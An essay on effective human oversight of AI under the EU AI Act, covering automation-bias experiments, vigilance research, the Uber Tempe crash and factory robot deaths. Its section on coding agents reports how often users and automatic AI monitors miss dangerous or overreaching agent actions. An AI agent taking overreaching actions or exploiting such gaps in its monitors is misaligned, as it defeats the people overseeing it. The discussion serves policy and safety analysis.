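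The wait until August 2028 is mostly due to the same amendment's postponement of the high-risk requirements for all regulated products, which had been set for August 2027. Machinery would have had to wait even if it had stayed in Section A, but Article 14 would then have started to apply automatically in August 2028. Now that machinery is in Section B, there will be no corresponding duty until a delegated act creates one, so the wait will be longer if the Commission is late.

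### How much of Article 14 will carry over

The Commission has considerable freedom because the delegated acts need only "reflect" what is "relevant". The ETUC wants it to transfer every relevant safeguard in full. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on the acts' exact content and on how far they adapt the requirements to machines. Article 14 is among the provisions the Commission must consider, so it could hardly leave out human oversight altogether, but copying the article word for word would cause problems.

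The most difficult part is Article 14's requirement that an overseer be able to override or reverse the system's output. If the camera detects a person near the robot arm and stops the arm, overriding that output could mean restarting it while the person is still there. But the Machinery Regulation forbids operators to modify settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. A delegated act could reconcile the two requirements by letting operators slow or stop the arm at any time, but not cancel a protective stop until the danger had passed.

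Machinery law and Article 14 have a smaller conflict over the stop button. Machinery law does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Article 14 has no such exception, because the negotiators dropped the one Parliament had proposed. The machinery rule is more sensible here, and the Commission should keep it.

Article 14's duty to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations would add the most to machinery law. Manufacturers must already tell users about residual risks and any training they need, but a similar rule would make it clearer that this information includes the AI system's known errors. If the camera cannot detect people behind a stack of pallets, the people who stack the pallets and restart the arm need to know, even if nobody watches the arm while it runs.

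Article 26 is missing from the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. The Commission could therefore require manufacturers to make machines that people can oversee, without a matching rule that factories appoint someone competent to oversee them. The omission is understandable, because Annex III deals with how manufacturers design and build machines, and employers' duties would fit badly there. The Machinery Regulation lets member states protect workers who use machines, as long as they do not require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. Whether a factory must assign an overseer to its AI-controlled machines may then depend on its country.

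## Whether understanding makes overseers better

Experiments can test whether overseers who know more about an AI system catch more of its errors. Researchers show one group only the system's output and another group the same output with extra information, such as an explanation or the system's accuracy. They then compare how often each group rejects wrong outputs. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a doctor decides whether to accept a suggested diagnosis.

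### Experts who follow wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that radiologists who know their field well can still follow a wrong suggestion. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

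| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have made 12 mistakes in those 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would make about 15, and a very experienced one between 11 and 12. The very experienced radiologists caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions but lost almost all of that benefit by rejecting correct ones.

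The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. The AI was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

In other studies, experience gave better protection against AI errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI risk estimate that was either sound or deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates but 45.3% with wrong ones. Advanced residents did about equally well with both (90.7% and 89.3%). In *Automation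 bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI system wrongly marked harmless spots, inexperienced readers rated 23% of these scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

These experienced doctors had no special training on the AI system, so they were probably drawing on their knowledge of the job, such as what an aneurysm looks like. That knowledge is part of the "competence" that Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires of overseers, and falls outside the three depths of understanding a system.

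### When a person improves on the system

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Results varied greatly between experiments. Showing people an explanation or the system's confidence in its output made no significant difference.

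Whether the person or the AI system was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the system's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

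Expecting a human and an AI system to do better together than either could alone, however, sets a demanding standard for oversight. Gaube and colleagues rank it above the more modest aims of taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors. An overseer who lowers overall accuracy may still reduce harm if missed errors do much more damage than wrong overrides. Results are most informative about this when they separate the cases the system got right from those it got wrong.

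### Explaining each output

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI system classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model.

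| Change in lay participants' accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI system was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When it was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Average over the 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation looks better on average only because the system was usually right. If the system had been right half the time, participants who reacted the same way would have lost about 4 points with the explanation and 3 without it. The explanation made people follow the system more closely without making them better at telling when to follow it. That does not help an overseer, whose main task is to catch errors.

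This is partly because the language model wrote its text to justify a prediction the classifier had already made, so it produced justifications for wrong predictions as readily as for right ones. In one case the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation cited asymmetry between the mole's two halves, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. A layperson could see something like that asymmetry in the photograph and take it as confirmation.

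Checking such an argument requires knowledge that the reader may lack. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. Fluent writing adds to the problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links displayed step-by-step reasoning to the impression that the AI knows better than the reader, although it treats deference as dependent on the person and the task.

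Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on naming skin diseases from photographs. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not lower their accuracy and that they did best with the AI's prediction alone. But without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, and Columbia DBMI reports that this effect was particularly strong with written explanations.

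Explanations did better in an experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with images. A control group worked alone. Each of the others saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis without a real explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without a real explanation.

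Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it set out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but a comparison limited to cases where all formats were equally right or wrong showed no significant advantage. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with hardly any explanation. With the list of five, they accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time, perhaps because a list gives the impression that the alternatives have already been considered.

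Many other studies of explanations measure trust instead. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counts 33 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' trust, and 24 of them reported an improvement. Only six studies in the review measured safety. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one showed no effect. Greater trust is a doubtful measure of success because an explanation that persuades doctors to accept wrong outputs would also increase trust.

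### Giving the system's overall accuracy

An overseer can use a single accuracy figure to judge how far to trust a system on average, but not to decide which outputs to reject. A recruiter who learns that a hiring tool is right 90% of the time can't tell from that figure alone whether one applicant's score is more reliable than another's.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of an accuracy figure and a warning about each case. They gave 72 physicians, all with AI training, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three other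 language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The trial does not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light, but the light probably accounted for most of the combined effect. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases, so it could not show which three recommendations were flawed. It also described ChatGPT's performance on a benchmark, not in a trial where researchers had corrupted half of its recommendations.

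### Giving the error pattern

An overseer who knows which types of case a system gets wrong knows when to stop relying on it. The hiring tool, for example, sorts 200 applicants and gets 20 wrong, including 12 of the 30 who have a career break. Suppose a recruiter who decides without the tool is wrong 20% of the time, whoever the applicant is.

| What the recruiter does | Errors among 30 applicants with a career break | Errors among the other 170 | Total |
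|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every decision by the tool | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Decides every case without the tool | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Decides only the career-break cases without the tool | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The recruiter makes twice as many mistakes as the tool overall, yet improves the results by taking over the cases the tool handles badly. A recruiter who knew only that the tool was 90% accurate would do best to accept all its results. Knowing how the tool computes a score would help only if it let the recruiter work out which cases go wrong, and the provider's tests already show this.

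The calculation depends on the recruiter being wrong less often than the tool on the cases they take over, which here means less than 40% of the time. It also depends on the recruiter judging those cases independently. A recruiter who sees the low score first may be drawn towards it, as the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were, so the interface should hide the score for applicants with a career break until the recruiter has decided.

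Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to testing this. Online workers saw an AI system's predictions and sometimes also a description of its accuracy on that type of item. The system was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, which was still worse than the system by itself. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system's help. These figures fit the first condition, since a warning that the system handles certain reviews badly is of little use to somebody who can barely tell a fake review from a real one. However, they do not show how much the descriptions contributed.

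### Training the overseer

General training in AI does not reliably protect people from wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

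The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

In the talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the computer scientist Qazi (2026) gives a more encouraging figure, crediting AI training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. But according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all the doctors received at least 10 hours of training, and the trial tested whether access to ChatGPT-4o then helped them. The difference was 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, whose physicians had no such course, so training may help doctors use good advice. However, the trials also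 differed in their doctors, models and settings, and using good advice is a different skill from rejecting bad advice.

These courses resemble the AI literacy that Article 4 of the AI Act promotes. They taught doctors about language models in general, not which kinds of case a particular system gets wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 pilot exercise, 185 medical students heard a similarly general lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. Their accuracy rose once they could use a chatbot, but this again measures the chatbot's benefit more than the lecture's. A course about a particular system's errors would be a fairer test of the first view. For example, it could show recruiters 50 CVs that their hiring tool had misjudged, then test them on new CVs.

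### Why awareness of automation bias may not reduce it

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that they know of no other EU law that explicitly names a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough, because psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. Its causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, interface design and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable. A recruiter with 150 CVs left late in the day may know about automation bias and still not have time to read each one.

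Eye-tracking supports this account. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers the median reader found fell from 71% to 39% when AI suggestions missed the cancer. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. To help, a warning about bias would have to change where readers look as well as what they believe.

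The Act also assigns the duty awkwardly. The provider must enable awareness and controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and chooses the staff. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes of the bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than put a notice in the manual. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Some of the most useful measures, such as giving each recruiter fewer files, need not raise anyone's awareness.

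A warning that works may also lead overseers to override the AI more often when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves the decision with a person.

The duty will be difficult to enforce because an authority can rarely tell from a single decision whether an overseer relied too much on the system, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could review the information given to overseers or look at time stamps. For example, time stamps showing that an overseer approved forty rejections in two minutes would be fairly persuasive evidence of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier also propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change as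 the evidence does.

Data protection law already takes into account more than what the reviewer knows. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

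### What the evidence supports at each depth

The experiments hardly test whether knowing a system's purpose and limits helps overseers, because they nearly always use the system for its intended task. The case for this knowledge rests mostly on common sense, as in the example of the hiring tool that nobody had tested on Polish CVs.

The evidence that overseers benefit from knowing a system's error pattern is stronger, though still indirect. Physicians did better when they received a warning about particular cases, and people tend to improve on a system's results where they are better at the task than it is. An overseer who knows the error pattern can therefore take over the cases in which the system is weak. This evidence justifies telling overseers about known errors, which costs the provider little, but it does not justify assuming that overseers will catch those errors.

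Requiring every overseer to know a system's inner workings has the least support. Explanations of single outputs have helped some experts but misled many novices. However, a heat map or a paragraph of reasons shows only a small part of how a system works, and the reasons may not describe the real computation. The results are therefore evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, but they provide little evidence about whether studying the whole system helps a technician find failures that nobody has recorded.

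### How laboratory tasks differ from the job

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most workplaces. The system was wrong on 2 of 12 photographs in Xu and colleagues' experiment with laypeople, and half of ChatGPT's recommendations were flawed in the 2026 trial in which physicians saw a traffic light. A recruiter whose tool is wrong in 2% of cases may see dozens of good decisions between two bad ones and stop looking for mistakes. But a recruiter who uses the tool for a year can also learn what kinds of mistakes it tends to make, if anyone points them out, while participants who see only six or twelve cases cannot.

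The participants also had to give their own answer in every case. Many real overseers monitor a stream of outputs and must first notice that one needs attention, and answering questions about written cases is poor preparation for that. Even in medicine, most randomised trials of language models have used static written cases rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Trial participants' mistakes also don't harm patients.

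In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study overseers at work, including how often they override a system and how they understand their role. A large employer could go further by running an experiment in which half of its recruiters get the standard instructions, the other half also get a description of the tool's known error pattern, and both groups have wrong scores planted in their queues. With 200 planted files in each group, the employer could reliably detect a rise from 45% to 60% in the share of wrong scores caught, if the files were spread over enough recruiters. It would also have to compare how often each group overturned correct decisions.

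## Whether a supervisor can notice and act in time

An overseer who knows exactly where a system goes wrong must still be paying attention when it does and act before anyone gets hurt. The experiments on doctors hardly tested either ability.

### How attention fades

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer a watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in an American study of teams such as tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test for it.

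In Mackworth's Clock Test, a pointer moved around a plain dial one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly until the two-hour session ended. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

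Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. A phone call halfway through a two-hour session, telling people to try harder, also sharply improved their performance. But warning people to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the phone call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A provider that tells overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 suggests, should therefore not expect this to keep them alert for longer.

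Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they monitor, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek noted in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026). Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one they are unsure about. They may also look away or think about something else.

The cause matters because an overseer who becomes reluctant to intervene catches fewer errors but also overturns fewer correct decisions, while one who has stopped looking catches no errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 50% and the rate of wrong overrides falls from 3% to 2%. The total number of errors falls from 374 to 296. But if a missed error is as harmful as ten wrong overrides, the weighted total rises from 1,094 to 1,196.

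The 10% decline was measured in a laboratory, and a supervisor on a factory floor would probably do worse. People detect signals less reliably the rarer they are. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, whereas a good system may run for weeks without a dangerous failure.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with a task they do badly. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator then has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

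Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's research that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect them. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work well for years probably won't. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy readings without taking them in. If a computer decides faster and from more data than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

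Taking over is difficult too, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand brings it smoothly to the new level, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly when something else has already gone wrong. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reported that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to form this picture, but a supervisor who must take over within seconds has no time to do so.

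This is a problem for the view that overseers must understand the system, because their understanding fades as well. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they retain little from classroom teaching unless they also do practical exercises. A recruiter who checks for the hiring tool's usual errors every day will remember them, but an operator who learned two years ago how the robot arm's camera fails, and hasn't needed to know since, may have forgotten. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either running the system by hand or using a simulator, and noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

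*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people work only as a liability, since few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation. The objection is fair, and Bainbridge also expected operators to fill the gaps that written procedures leave. But a person who improvises well in an unforeseen situation may still be bad at watching a system until one arises.

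### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and it was travelling at about 70 km/h on a lit road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

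| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
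| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without identifying her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

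Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system played no sound when the delay began. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

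The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar result on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably.

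The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and records showed that her phone account was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down at where the phone lay. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

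Her three weeks of training covered the system's limitations, and Uber's course included exercises with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

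An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. But the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Volvo's built-in braking did not depend on her attention or on whether she followed the company's phone policy, so the crash is good evidence for such braking over a lone human monitor.

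The case also shows a company choosing the weaker safeguard. Uber made the operator its main protection in an emergency while removing other layers. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one so that it could run more test cars. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. There was a real technical obstacle to keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, but Uber had resolved it by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash, by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system took priority. ISO 12100 would have required designers to look for such a solution before relying on a human supervisor.

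Uber's own software complicates the case for built-in safety. It could also brake automatically, and it detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but it delayed braking because its designers had given such high priority to avoiding false alarms. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though only at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

### Taking over and watching several machines

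About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had successfully taken manual control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. One routine takeover is weak evidence of how fast people can react in an emergency, but the final alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver. In Volvo's simulation, Volvo's own system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact, half a second less than she had needed earlier. It would have braked automatically 1.4 seconds before impact.

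An alert is useful only if it leaves a person time to look up, work out what is happening and act. A driving system can warn early enough about a limit it can predict, such as the edge of the mapped area, but not about a hazard it has failed to recognise.

A person who supervises several vehicles remotely must also divide their attention among them. Laboratory results on watching several displays are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment with three displays in which performance declined from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but their detection was far from perfect throughout.

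A remote supervisor may also be busy when a vehicle needs help. Suppose one person supervises 12 driverless warehouse vehicles, each of which calls for help about once every two hours, for five minutes at a time. The calls fill nearly half of the supervisor's time. If they come at random, about four in ten will arrive while the supervisor is helping another vehicle. A vehicle can wait if it has already stopped safely, but not if it needs the supervisor to stop it. The Machinery Regulation sensibly requires driverless vehicles like these to perform their safety functions by themselves.

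### What users of AI coding agents approve

AI coding agents write and run code for users, and many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the figure had reached 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model assesses the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the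 same commands.

These testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. But the decline over a session fits the research on vigilance, and even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

When the agent presented a whole plan, users were much more critical and rejected it 39% of the time. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, asking a person one substantial question is probably a better use of their attention than asking many small ones.

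Developers have responded by automating most approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for OpenAI's agent Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and name reviewer fatigue as one of the problems with manual approval. In their illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7, and the agent stopped to ask the user 3 times.

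Automatic checks also miss overreaching actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's check let through 81% of them in deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users began changing how they supervised agents before the defaults changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 17% of interruptions, for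 example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Sorting tasks by the time available

How much a supervisor can do depends largely on how quickly a failure causes harm. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. A process that fails within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, they should not build the process. When a failure develops at a speed between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking.

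The same approach works for AI systems:

| Time available | Example | Live supervision | Alerts | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | A robot arm swings towards a worker | Too slow | Too late | Can find the cause but cannot undo the injury |
| Seconds to minutes | A car approaches a pedestrian, or an agent starts deleting files | Works only while the person is attentive and in practice | Work if they come early enough and the person knows what to do | Can prevent a repeat, and sometimes repair the damage |
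| Hours or more | A hiring tool ranks applicants | Constant watching is unnecessary | Can pick out doubtful cases | Works if the reviewer can still change the decision |

Tasks in the first row need a built-in safeguard, and the draft European standard on oversight has a heading for cases in which real-time intervention is infeasible. For tasks in the middle row, it is usually safer for the system to stop automatically and a person to decide what happens next, since that decision can wait, than to count on the person's attention, as Uber did. The risk is easy to miss because an attentive person could often manage these tasks.

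Designers can often give a supervisor more time to act. If a hiring tool holds rejections for a day before sending them, the recruiter has time to correct them. A coding agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, so people could concentrate their approvals on those. But even a long deadline can leave too little time for each case. A recruiter with two hours to review 200 applications has 36 seconds for each.

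### Whether breaks, feedback and alarms can restore attention

Supporters of human supervision can reply that tired, bored people do badly because their employers give them bad working conditions. Research partly supports this. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to tell signals from the background also fell much less with regular feedback (effect size 0.40) than without it (1.09).

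An employer could apply these findings by alternating half-hour watches with half-hour breaks and by giving overseers feedback. The breaks require two people for each post, though whoever is off watch could do other work. Feedback requires somebody to know the right answers, which an employer can ensure by planting errors. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, which is still eight times as long as Mackworth's participants watched before their break. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the problem.

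Better alarms also help, especially audible ones, because people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals in long monitoring tasks. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse operators.

These measures are worthwhile when a task leaves the supervisor minutes or hours to act, and the "support" that Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers could reasonably include them. They help much less when the supervisor has only a fraction of a second, because the stopping-distance calculation for the robot arm already assumed that the supervisor was paying attention.

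## Whether built-in safeguards protect factory workers better than supervision

No study appears to have compared factories that use built-in safeguards to protect people with factories that rely on someone watching the machine. The second kind would be hard to find because safety law generally requires guards or protective devices on dangerous machines. The stopping-distance calculation gives a strong reason to expect safeguards to do better when a robot arm can reach a person within a second, but injury data can test that expectation only indirectly.

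### Deaths and severe injuries

The most detailed count of deaths, *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), found 41 in 26 years. Layne searched the case descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved.

| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of the 41 |
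|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary | 34 | 83% |
| The robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| The description mentions maintenance | 24 | 59% |
| The description mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

Seventeen of the maintenance cases specify the work, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The figures for maintenance and cages are minimums because many descriptions are short. Descriptions that mention a cage may not include where the person stood or whether the guard worked, so these figures don't show how many people died inside a guarded area.

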